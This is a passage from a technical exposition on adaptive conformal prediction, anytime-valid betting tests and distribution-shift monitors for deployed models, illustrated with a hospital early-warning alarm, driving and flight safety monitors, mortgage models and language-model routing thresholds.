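All three repairs need knowledge about the change that the hospital may lack. Gibbs and Candès avoid this with adaptive conformal inference, which uses the outcomes as they arrive. The method replaces the fixed error rate α in the calculation of the threshold with a setting α(t), which changes after each case:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

Here err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. For the alarm, t counts urgent cases, and the threshold is set so that a share α(t) of past urgent patients' risk scores fall below it. If α is 5% and γ is 0.01, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the alarm more sensitive. A caught case raises α(t) by 0.05 points, so 19 caught cases offset one miss. If α(t) drops below 0, the alarm sounds for everyone, and if it rises above 1, the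 alarm stays silent.

The guarantee follows from these two extremes. When α(t) is below 0, a miss is impossible, so the next step is upwards. When it is above 1, every urgent case is a miss, so the next step is downwards. Since no step is as large as γ, α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ Σ(α − err(t)),

and therefore

Σ(err(t) − α) = (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ.

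The right-hand side is largest in size when α(T+1) is at one end of its range. Dividing by T gives the bound that Gibbs and Candès prove:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(γT).

The derivation contains no probabilities, so the bound holds for every sequence of cases, even one that an adversary designs.

With α and α(1) at 5%, the bound allows a gap of 9.6 percentage points between the miss rate and its target after 1,000 urgent cases if γ is 0.01, and a gap of 2 points if γ is 0.05. This bound covers both too many and too few misses, but the hospital only has to worry about too many, and the limit on those is much tighter. Because α(T+1) is at least −γ, the number of misses can exceed αT by at most (α(1) + γ)/γ, which is six for γ = 0.01 and two for γ = 0.05.

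| Step size γ | Bound on the gap after 1,000 urgent cases | Highest possible average miss rate | Drop in α(t) after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 19.1 points | 6.1% | 0.475 points |
| 0.01 | 9.6 points | 5.6% | 0.95 points |
| 0.05 | 2.0 points | 5.2% | 4.75 points |

A large step causes more false alerts. With γ = 0.05, one miss lowers α(t) from 5% to 0.25%, and a second miss right afterwards lowers it to −4.5%. The alarm then sounds for every inpatient until about 18 more urgent cases have occurred. If 5% of inpatients become urgent, it sounds for about 360 patients. The bound on misses depends on being able to alert for everyone, which a ward could not sustain for long.

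Gibbs and Candès tested the method on two problems with a target coverage of 90%. In one, they predicted the daily volatility of stock prices with a model refitted on the last 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over 500-day windows. With a fixed α, coverage sometimes fell far below the target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method and γ = 0.005, coverage varied no more than chance would explain. They showed results for four stocks that they picked because the fixed method failed on them, but reported that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

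In the other test, they predicted the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020. They ordered the counties by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped whenever the count moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%.

These results are much better than the guarantee, which allows a gap of 36 percentage points between the error rate and its target over 500 days with γ = 0.005. The results also depended on the score. When Gibbs and Candès scored the stock predictions by the plain error instead of dividing it by the predicted volatility, the adaptive method's coverage swung widely too, because the typical size of the plain error changes with the market.

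The method also needs the outcome of every case, preferably before the next case arrives. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem, and the hospital has to wait up to 24 hours for each outcome. Its records leave out emergencies that an alert helped to prevent, so the method counts too few successes and makes the alarm more sensitive than necessary. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies how to learn when only part of the feedback arrives.

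### What a correct average can hide

A correct long-run average can hide high risks for particular patients and groups, as well as bad periods. If older patients make up 30% of urgent cases, miss rates of 2% for younger patients and 12% for older ones average 5% overall.

Even a method that ignores the data can get the average right. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that outputs the largest possible set in a fraction 1 − α of cases and an empty set in the rest. An alarm could do the same by repeatedly sounding for everyone until 19 urgent cases have occurred and then staying silent until it has missed one. Its miss rate would be 5%, but it would not help nurses identify urgent cases. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) concludes that a correct long-run average does not ensure reliable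 coverage at any one time or informative sets.

Adaptive conformal inference uses the data, so it usually does better than this. Gibbs and Candès prove a bound on the typical gap between the error rate at a single moment and its target, assuming that the environment moves between hidden states in a regular pattern and the method has run for a long time. If the ideal setting of α(t) changes by 0.00001 per case on average, and the score distribution is well estimated, the best step size is about 0.0045 and the bound is about 7 percentage points (as a root mean square). Even for slow change under favourable assumptions, this is too weak to show that today's miss rate meets a limit of 5%.

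Keeping the average very close to its target can make the individual predictions worse. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares such methods with an ideal one that knows the distribution. Suppose the patient population does not change and an ideal alarm misses each urgent patient with a probability of exactly 5%. Over 10,000 urgent cases it misses 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 22. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.05 never misses more than 502. It can only stay within that limit by becoming more sensitive after each miss and less sensitive after a series of caught cases, although the population is the same.

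To measure this drawback, Gui and colleagues require that the average error after T cases differ from the target by at most κT^(−β), where κ is a constant and a larger β means a tighter limit. They then count the cases in which the method is right and the ideal method is wrong, or the reverse. No method can keep this number below the order of √T, because it has to learn the distribution from past cases. The limit on the average error does not raise this minimum when β is at most 1/2, but for a larger β the number grows at least as fast as T^β.

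Adaptive conformal inference produces more disagreements than it has to. When its step sizes shrink at the rate the limit allows, the number of disagreements grows as T^((1+β)/2). For β = 1/2 and T = 10,000 cases, that is on the order of 1,000 disagreements instead of 100.

Gui and colleagues reach the lower order by changing what ordinary conformal prediction does in two cases. When one more error would break the limit, their method outputs every possible answer. When one more correct set would push the average error too low, it outputs an empty set to force an error. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 steps each, it differed from the ideal less often than adaptive conformal inference did at all three tightness levels they compared.

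A hospital would never miss a patient on purpose, so it can drop this half of the rule and limit only how far misses exceed the target. By Gui and colleagues' formula for unequal limits, the penalty then stays on the order of √T however tight the upper limit is. These results all apply to data that do not change. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift while enforcing the same limit.

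### Later versions

Much of the later work tries to make the adaptive method more reliable over short periods. One difficulty is choosing the step size, because the best value depends on how fast the data change, which nobody knows in advance. Gibbs and Candès at first chose it by trial, then in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposed a version that adapts it as outcomes arrive.

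Another difficulty is that the scores of old cases come from a model that has since changed. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) corrects past predictions using newer data before calibrating. The table compares its results on two artificial data sets, with a target coverage of 90%, with the range for four models without this correction.

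| Data set | Coverage with correction | Coverage without | Average width with correction | Average width without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 90.5% | 91.4–95.8% | 2.89 | 3.86–6.27 |
| Setting 2 | 90.3% | 91.5–93.7% | 2.13 | 2.54–2.81 |

All the methods met the target on average, so the main gain is narrower ranges. The method's coverage over 250-step windows also stayed close to 90% after a shift at step 251, when the other methods did worse. The test does not show whether the same would happen with real data.

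The 2023 work that describes the trivial method also proposes a remedy that limits regret over every interval of time. Regret is a method's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. The loss depends on how far the threshold is from the score and on which side. The trivial method has high regret because its thresholds are always far too high or far too low. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback* says the remedy guarantees coverage over all intervals, but Gui and colleagues object that low regret does not by itself imply correct coverage.

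Low regret does not by itself guarantee coverage. Suppose every score is 1 and a method always sets the threshold at 0.999. Its loss is tiny because the threshold is almost perfect, yet every one of its sets misses the true answer. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines which stronger forms of regret would guarantee coverage, including coverage for each group.

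The hospital can run the adaptive method separately in each group if the groups do not overlap. The limit on excess misses then holds for every group, but it takes longer to become useful because each group has fewer cases. If older patients make up a tenth of urgent cases, only 100 of the first 1,000 are older. Six excess misses among those 100 raise their average miss rate by six percentage points, while six among all 1,000 raise the overall rate by only 0.6 points. Methods also exist for overlapping groups, such as older patients and patients with diabetes, but they are more complicated and require further assumptions about the scores.

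*Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines the adaptive update with weights that favour recent cases similar to the new one. This lets the threshold differ between kinds of patient without predefined groups. The weights improve the fit for each patient only if enough similar cases are available, and the long-run average still guarantees nothing for an individual patient.

Another option is to give up the guarantee for arbitrary data and aim for correct coverage at each step. Gui and colleagues report that Liang and colleagues did this in 2026 by combining recalibration with a drift detector. The method's error is close to the lowest possible for the class of methods they study, whether the data change suddenly at unknown times or drift by a limited total amount. However, the cases must be independent, and the method does not enforce long-run average coverage if these assumptions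 are false.

### Driver alerts, robot arms and test flights

Conformal methods suit robots and vehicles because engineers can seldom specify how the surroundings will behave but can often record or simulate many runs. Luo and colleagues built a system that warns a driver when another road user is about to come too close. An existing program forecasts where other road users will move, and the system compares the forecast distance with the distances forecast in past dangerous situations. They tested it on two sets of recorded drives, one with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and one with about 16,000 scenes. They had only 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration.

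Across 100 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the proven bound, and on the Boston and Singapore data false alerts occurred in well under 1% of safe situations. The miss rate varied considerably between splits, although Luo and colleagues report that it varied little. For a target of 4%, the variance on the larger data set was 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which exceeds the target. Chance alone would produce nearly as large a spread with about 50 dangerous situations each for calibration and testing. An engineer who calibrates such a system once can therefore easily end up with twice the intended miss rate.

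Luo and colleagues also calibrated a warning that a robot arm is about to fail to pick up an object. In tests on simulated objects with a target miss rate of 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alerts for 11% of successful grasps. Raising the target to 10% reduced false alerts to 4%. When they replaced the model's predictions with random numbers, the miss rate still stayed within its bound, but the system raised false alerts for 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

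They reshuffled the data before each split, so the calibration and test cases were exchangeable by design. They changed only how common dangerous situations were, which cannot affect a method that calibrates on those situations alone.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain. The pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each way, and the flight counts as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. The monitor must warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that happens. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three recorded states. The monitor then compares how close the prediction is to states from past unsafe flights and to states from safe ones, and calibrates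 the difference by conformal prediction.

The miss rate stayed below every target tested, with ten calibration sets of 50 unsafe flights each and 500 test flights. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration itself, separated safe from unsafe flights better, but Feldman and colleagues argue that such a score may not be available when the safety limit is more complicated. All the flights were simulated, and the test aircraft came from the same range of parameters as the calibration aircraft. The guarantee would not cover a real aircraft outside that range, which is what a test flight is meant to reveal. A quarter of a second is also barely enough time for a person to react.

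Zhao and colleagues tested their methods under a shift. They wanted to predict during a run, with a probability of at least 80%, whether a system would satisfy its specification. One task was predicting whether an F-16 fighter would stay at least 60 feet above the ground. They calibrated on 2,000 simulated flights, then increased the standard deviation of the noise in the height from 3 to 3.5 feet. In 50 repetitions, their most direct method reached 80% coverage when they allowed for a shift of 0.142. Without that allowance, it fell short.

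In the other task, a simulated robot arm had to show a box to a human inspector and put it down elsewhere without moving too fast near the person. The shift changed where the box started by one centimetre in each direction. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions of starting positions was about 0.1, but the estimated distance between the score distributions was only 0.051 for the direct method. Allowing for the smaller distance was enough to restore the coverage.

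A variant that also indicates which requirement is in danger, and when, has to control the prediction errors at every future step. An earlier method by Lindemann and colleagues divided the accepted failure rate among the steps. With a failure rate of 20% and 13 steps, it could have tolerated a shift of at most 0.015, but the estimated shift in this experiment was 0.076. Zhao and colleagues calibrate a single score, the largest scaled error over all steps, so the full 20% applies to that one score.

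Zhao and colleagues used hundreds of runs from the changed system to find the size of the shift. An engineer with that many runs could calibrate on them directly and would not need the allowance. Before deployment nobody has such runs, so engineers must assume a size for the shift. Zhao and colleagues accept this and suggest treating the size as a tuning parameter.

The adaptive method avoids that assumption. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies it to systems that plan with a learned and possibly wrong model of their surroundings. A long-run average is less useful there than in weather or stock forecasts, because a single error may be a crash that ends the system's operation.

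In control, the threshold affects how the system behaves and therefore which cases it encounters. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines this problem for several agents that move near one another. Suppose a group of robots calibrates its safety margins on a hundred trial runs and then increases them. Each robot now takes wider turns and the others respond, so the prediction errors no longer follow the distribution of the trial runs and the old guarantee may not hold. The paper proposes bounding how much the new margins can change each score and enlarging the calibrated threshold accordingly.

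## Monitoring a deployed system and deciding when to raise the alarm

A hospital that leaves its alarm unchanged after release needs to notice if the miss rate rises above 5%. Suppose it tests each month's urgent cases, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, meaning a wrong report about the system, not an unnecessary alert about a patient. If the tests are independent, the probability that a stable system gets through 24 of them without a false alarm is 0.95²⁴, or 29%. The hospital therefore has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a team that tests every day at the same 5% level will almost certainly see false alarms within a year.

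If the hospital plans exactly 24 tests, it can run each one at a level of 5%/24, or about 0.21%, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. However, each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm, and the hospital has to stop after the 24th. The hospital would do better with an anytime-valid test, whose false-alarm probability stays bounded however often people check the data.

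### Testing by betting

Imagine a gambler who bets that the miss rate is above the limit. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each urgent case changes it to

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(loss − limit)).

The loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a caught case, the limit is 0.05, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the outcome. With λ = 1.053, each miss doubles the stake and each caught case multiplies it by 0.947. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the stake stays the same on average. If the miss rate is lower, the stake shrinks on average. No bet size can make the stake grow on average while the system meets its limit, because the expected value of loss − limit is then zero or negative.

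Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, states that such a stake rarely becomes large:

P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. Since none of the bets is favourable, the expected final stake is at most 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the expected final stake above 1. So a hospital that raises the alarm at a stake of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if someone checks the stake after every patient for decades.

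*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to data that may change in any way, and the cases need not be independent or come from one distribution. The false-alarm guarantee requires only that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that λ lies between 0 and 1/limit, and that the expected loss of each case, given all earlier cases, stays within the limit.

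The speed of detection depends on how quickly the stake grows when the limit is broken. At a true miss rate p, the logarithm of the stake changes on average by

p · ln(1 + 0.95λ) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − 0.05λ)

per urgent case. For p = 10% and λ = 1.053, this is 0.0207. Since ln 20 is about 3, the stake reaches 20 after about 145 urgent cases with known outcomes. A hospital with 500 urgent cases per quarter would need just under a month. Luck matters a great deal, though, and roughly one time in ten the delay is more than twice as long.

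Small violations take far longer to detect. At a miss rate of 6%, even with the best bet, λ = 0.21, the stake takes about 3,000 urgent cases, or a year and a half, to reach 20. In that time the alarm misses about 180 patients, 30 more than the limit allows.

The best bet depends on the new miss rate, which the hospital does not know. With λ = 1.053, the stake tends to shrink at any miss rate below about 7.2%, so the test could run for years at a miss rate of 6% without an alarm. The hospital can guard against this by putting half the initial stake on λ = 1.053 and half on λ = 0.21. The total then reaches 20 by the time either half has grown 40-fold, which takes about 180 cases at a miss rate of 10% and 3,700 at 6%.

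Timans and colleagues instead adjust the bet to the losses so far. If m is their average and v their variance, they set

λ = (m − limit) / (v + (m − limit)²),

or zero if m is below the limit, and never let λ exceed half of 1/limit. The guarantee still holds because each bet uses only past outcomes.

### Why a long good period delays the alarm

A gambler who keeps betting against a good system loses almost everything. At a miss rate of 4% and λ = 1.053, the logarithm of the stake falls by 0.024 per urgent case, so after 1,000 cases the stake is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If the miss rate then jumps to 10%, the stake first has to recover, and the alarm comes after about 1,300 more cases, instead of the 145 needed if the stake had not shrunk. Timans and colleagues prove a worst-case delay that grows in proportion to the length of the good period.

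The remedy is to start a new test at every case, so that one begins just when the change happens. The false-alarm risk depends on how much money each test starts with. Farran divides a single initial stake among the possible starting times, with a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)) for the test that starts at case τ. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. A test that starts late has to grow more to make up for its small share, but the extra time this takes increases only with the logarithm of τ.

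Alternatively, every new test can start with a full stake of 1. The total grows by at most 1 per case on average while the system meets its limit. If the hospital raises the alarm at a total of 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 urgent cases, or five years. This is a different guarantee, because a false alarm will probably come eventually.

The table gives the approximate number of urgent cases between a jump from 4% to 10% and the alarm, with λ = 1.053 throughout.

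| Urgent cases before the jump | One test from the start | Restarts that share one stake | Restarts with full stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 180 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 810 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 11,900 | 1,040 | 450 |

The adaptive bet of Timans and colleagues avoids most of the loss because it stays at zero while the average loss is below the limit. But the average changes slowly. After 1,000 cases at 4%, it takes 200 cases at 10% to raise the average to the 5% limit, and betting starts only once the average exceeds it.

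Timans and colleagues shorten this delay with a sliding window that discards old cases. In one experiment, they monitored predictions about a ship's gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. The average delay was 1,416 steps without a window and 394 with a window of 50 steps. The guarantee still holds if the window affects only the size of the bet. If the window also removes old results from the stake, each step in effect starts a new test with a full stake, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the total risk of a false alarm.

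The betting test raised no false alarms in any of the experiments, although a rate of 10% was allowed. This caution slows detection. In another experiment, a model had to distinguish photographs of everyday objects from pictures of house numbers, and the house numbers became increasingly common. With a 50-step window, the betting test took an average of 349 steps to detect that the error rate had passed its limit. A simple average of the last 50 losses took only 77 steps, but its false-alarm rate exceeded 10% for 71% of the decision thresholds monitored.

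### What to monitor

The betting test needs the outcome of each case. Inputs and risk scores are available immediately, which makes it tempting to monitor them instead.

SafeML, which Koorosh Aslansefat and colleagues proposed in 2020, is an early method of this kind. It compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data, using standard distance measures. One is the largest gap between the cumulative frequencies. If 90% of urgent patients were under 80 in the training data and 70% are now, the gap is at least 0.2. The system keeps using the model while the distance is small, and a person takes over when it is too large. The distance indicates how unfamiliar the inputs are but does not give an error rate.

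A shift is harmful if it pushes the monitored risk above its limit, and harmless otherwise. A hard winter with twice as many urgent patients is harmless if the limit applies to the alarm's miss rate, though an input monitor may still signal. The same winter is harmful if the limit applies to missed patients per 1,000 inpatients. A new disease with normal-looking readings can raise the miss rate without visibly changing the inputs.

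A hospital can use risk scores to estimate the miss rate before any outcome is known. Suppose the scores of a group of inpatients add up to 50, of which 2 come from patients below the alarm's threshold. If the scores are correct probabilities, the hospital should expect 50 urgent cases and 2 misses, a miss rate of 4%. But the new disease would not change this estimate, because its victims have low scores. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that methods that don't use outcomes need assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. In the clinical systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration deteriorated first.

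| What the hospital monitors | Needs outcomes | Harmful change it can miss | Harmless change that can trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | No | A new disease with normal readings | More urgent cases in winter |
| Risk scores | No | The same disease | More urgent cases in winter |
| Calibration | Yes | More patients of a kind the alarm often misses | Better calibration |
| Misses | Yes | A small or brief rise | None, apart from chance |

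If the alarm's risk scores are calibrated for both younger and older patients, they stay calibrated when the geriatric ward opens, even though the overall miss rate rises to 6%.

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas based their method on the distinction between harmless and harmful shifts in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022). As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method compares the average risk since deployment with the risk before it. The monitor signals when

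L(t) > U + tolerance,

where U is an upper confidence bound on the old risk and L(t) is a lower bound on the average risk so far. L(t) has to be valid at all times simultaneously. The probability of a false alarm is then at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds.

Comparing the system with its own past loses some precision. For the hospital's 2,000 test cases with 80 misses, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the miss rate of U = 6.7% at 95% confidence, while the exact binomial bound is 4.8%. A hospital with a fixed limit of 5% does not need U. The average since deployment is slow to change. After 10,000 urgent cases with a 4% miss rate, it exceeds 5% only after another 2,000 cases with a 10% miss rate. Timans and colleagues therefore test the current risk, whereas Zhang and colleagues prefer the average because they want to detect lasting deterioration. The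 current risk seems the better choice for urgent patients, because good results in earlier years do not help patients who arrive today.

### Monitoring calibration

Farran's PITMonitor tests for changes in calibration. It suits models that predict a whole distribution, such as one that gives a probability for every possible length of a hospital stay. If the model gives a 70% probability to a stay of at most six days, and the patient stays exactly six days, the probability integral transform (PIT) is 0.7. For a perfectly calibrated model, all PIT values between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

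PITMonitor ranks each new value among all the values so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor divides the possible ranks into 100 equal groups and bets on those that have come up most often. A lasting change makes some groups more common, so the bets start to win. The monitor detects only changes in the model's calibration, regardless of how well calibrated the model was to begin with.

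Farran compared PITMonitor with seven older detectors, each with its default settings, on 10,000 artificial data series. Each series had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. For each detector, the table gives the share of series with a false alarm before the change, the share in which it correctly detected the change, and the average detection delay, measured in cases.

| Detector | False alarms | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that spreads from a small region |
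|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 cases | 96.2%, 189 cases | 96.2%, 1,919 cases |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 cases | 99.1%, 27 cases | 99.1%, 115 cases |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 cases | 94.0%, 168 cases | 52.5%, 2,032 cases |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 cases | 90.0%, 666 cases | 22.0%, 2,050 cases |

The other four detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of the series. ADWIN, which compares averages within a window of variable length, did better than PITMonitor in every column. PITMonitor's advantage is that its false-alarm rate stays below 5% however long it runs, while ADWIN's 0.9% applies only to these 2,500 cases. A hospital that expects to monitor for ten years may value this guarantee, but it would have to accept slower detection.

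PITMonitor can also estimate when the change happened, which helps developers decide which records are out of date. The estimate was off by an average of 1.2 cases for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For the spreading change, the error was 1,839 cases, because the method tends to pick the phase when the change is strongest instead of when it begins.

The guarantee assumes that the transformed values are independent draws from one distribution until the change. A model whose calibration varies with the seasons can therefore cause false alarms. An improvement in calibration can also trigger the monitor. If a change follows a long stable period, its signal may fade before the stake has grown enough to raise an alarm, because the new values gradually join the history that the monitor uses to rank later ones. Farran suggests using fewer groups or periodically clearing the record of past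 ranks that determines the bets. Clearing this record does not weaken the false-alarm guarantee, because the stake carries over and each bet still depends only on past values.

### Missing and late outcomes

Finding out whether a model was right often takes a lot of work. A doctor may have to read the patient's file, or an expert may have to check a chatbot's answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a few verified outcomes with a second model's judgements.

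Suppose a second model checks 1,500 answers from a chatbot and finds errors in 12% of them. For another 100 answers, both people and the second model do the checking. People find errors in 9% of these, and the model in 11%. The second model thus seems to overstate the error rate by two percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

12% + (9% − 11%) = 10%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because it uses the verified answers to correct that model's bias. It is more precise than an estimate from the 100 verified answers alone if the second model is good, but can be less precise if the model is bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight the second model's judgements by how well they have matched the verified outcomes so far.

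They tested the method with one verified and 15 unverified cases per step, and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, five times the hospital's. In the first experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method signalled at about step 760. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which uses only verified outcomes, signalled at about step 800. A method that uses no verified outcomes did not signal during the experiment.

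In the second experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The monitor signalled at about step 530 when it used only verified answers. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, it signalled at step 450 on average, and with a much weaker model at step 509. Adding a second model shortened the delay, but even with GPT-4.1 it was 170 steps.

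The correction works only if the verified cases are a random sample of current cases. If doctors review only the patients for whom the alarm sounded, the sample contains no misses. A random sample avoids this problem, but if the hospital reviews one urgent case in ten, collecting the 145 outcomes that the betting test needs will take about 1,450 urgent cases.

Late outcomes are less of a problem than missing ones. The hospital can process the cases in their original order as soon as the results are in. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because each bet uses only the outcomes of earlier cases. The alarm is delayed by the length of the wait. A wait of 24 hours hardly matters when detection takes a month, but a lender may have to wait years to see whether a loan defaults.

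Outcomes that the system itself prevents are harder to handle. Suppose 100 patients would become urgent and the hospital's alarm misses four of them. Doctors treat the other 96 early, and in 40 of those cases the emergency never happens. The record then contains 60 urgent cases with four misses, a miss rate of 6.7%. With the best bet for that rate, the monitor would signal after about 1,100 recorded cases, even though the alarm's true miss rate of 4% is within its limit. Refining the statistical test cannot correct this, because the data omit the emergencies that were prevented.

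### Which borrowers repay early, and how many

A monitor is more useful if it reports what kind of change has occurred, not only that something has changed. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) develops such a monitor for models that predict which homeowners will pay off their mortgage early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, so the model predicts too few early repayments. It may still be as good as before at identifying the borrowers most likely to repay early.

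Xu describes the true probability of early repayment by

log-odds = a + b × (the model's log-odds),

where a is the general level and b, the slope, measures how strongly the model's scores relate to the outcome. The method treats the number of early repayments each month as given and considers only which loans they were. The level a then drops out of the calculation. For example, take two loans with log-odds of −3 and −4, exactly one of which is repaid early. The probability that it is the first is 1/(1 + e^(−b)), whatever the level. It is 73% if b = 1 and 62% if b = 0.5. A betting test based on these probabilities reacts to a weaker slope but not to a wave of refinancing.

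Xu tested the level and the slope separately on loans from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, using 69 million monthly records up to 2025. One model was retrained every January, and another stayed as it was in 2015. When monitoring began in January 2016, the initial estimate of the slope was 0.759, and only a slope below 0.646 counted as a violation. The level test raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. The slope test, which has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, had not raised one for either model by August 2025.

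A more sensitive rule tests for any change in the slope. It starts a new series of confidence intervals every month and signals a change when no single slope fits all of them. It signaled a decline for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. Its proven guarantee is weak, ensuring only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months. In simulations with a constant slope, however, it raised a false alarm within the 116 months in only 1.6% of runs for the unchanged model and 4.1% for the retrained one.

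The results also suggest that lenders should be careful when interpreting monthly changes in a common performance measure, the probability that the model scores a loan that is repaid early higher than one that is not. In the years up to 2015, a simulation with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the monthly variation in this measure for the retrained model (95% interval 57% to 100%). Most of the variation may therefore come from chance and changes in the loans rather than from changes in the model's ability to rank them. Xu's method assumes that borrowers act independently once the month's general level is taken into account, an assumption that a regional economic shock could violate.

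### Setting a threshold with the same bet

So far the gambler has bet that a system is unsafe. If the stake stays low, this does not show that the system is safe, because a small violation may simply need more time to show up. To collect evidence of safety, the gambler has to bet the other way, with

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(limit − loss)).

If the expected loss is above the limit at every step, this stake cannot grow in expectation. A large stake is therefore evidence that the limit is met. Timans and colleagues point out that this evidence remains valid permanently if the data do not change.

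In *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the reversed bet to reduce the computation that language models need. A slow model reasons at length before answering, while a fast one answers directly and scores its own uncertainty. The user gets the fast answer if the score is below a threshold and the slow one otherwise. A higher threshold saves more computation but allows more errors. Adaptive conformal inference would adjust such a threshold after every outcome, whereas this method raises it only once there is enough evidence that the higher value is safe.

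The system can measure the loss only when the slow model runs too, so it runs that model on a random share of the questions below the threshold. If that share is one in ten, each disagreement between the two models counts about ten times, to make up for the nine unchecked questions. The system keeps a separate stake for every candidate threshold. For data that do not change, it uses the highest threshold whose stake has reached 1/α, provided the stakes of all lower thresholds have too.

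In one experiment with a loss limit of 8%, the system sent only 19% of the questions to the slow model and produced 41% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than the slow model would have alone. In another, where the questions became harder over time, the adaptive threshold kept the average loss below the 5% limit, but a threshold fixed in advance did not. The loss measures disagreement with the slow model, so it does not count errors that both models make.

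For arbitrary data streams, Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter rule. Each threshold gets a share of the permitted error probability, so with 100 thresholds, equal shares and α = 10%, a stake has to reach 1,000 instead of 10. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the chosen threshold then satisfies

Σ λ(j) r(j) / Σ λ(j) ≤ limit

at every moment. Here r(j) is the expected loss that this threshold would have caused on question j, and λ(j) is the size of the bet on that question.

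Weighting the average by the bets makes this guarantee weaker than it looks. Suppose the bet was 1 for each of 900 easy questions with an expected loss of 2%, and 0.1 for each of the latest 100 questions, with an expected loss of 40%. The weighted average is (900 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.4)/910 = 2.4%, which is within a limit of 5%. But the unweighted average is 5.8%, and the risk for the next question may be 40%. The weighted average also measures the losses today's threshold would have produced in the past, not the losses from the thresholds actually in use.

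Yu and colleagues nevertheless also recommend the less strict rule when the data change, because it saves more computation and kept the loss within the limit in their experiments. Their results on changing data therefore come from a rule whose guarantee they have proved only for data that do not change.

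## Updating the model without making it less safe

When monitoring shows that the alarm misses too many urgent patients, the hospital will want to replace it with a retrained version. But nobody has used the new version yet, and it may be worse. A statistical test can limit the probability that an update makes the system less safe. The test has to allow for changes in the data and for the number of updates the hospital tries.

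### The Seldonian design

In 2019 Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced a general design for learning algorithms that rarely return an unsafe model. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, describes the usual version. The user defines a function g that is positive if a model is unsafe, and a tolerance δ for how often the algorithm may return an unsafe model. For the hospital, g could be the miss rate minus 5%, and δ could be 5%. The algorithm has four steps:

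1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to find a candidate model.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's g, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise return "no solution found".

If the algorithm finds no solution, the hospital keeps its baseline policy, the existing decision rule that it has accepted as safe.

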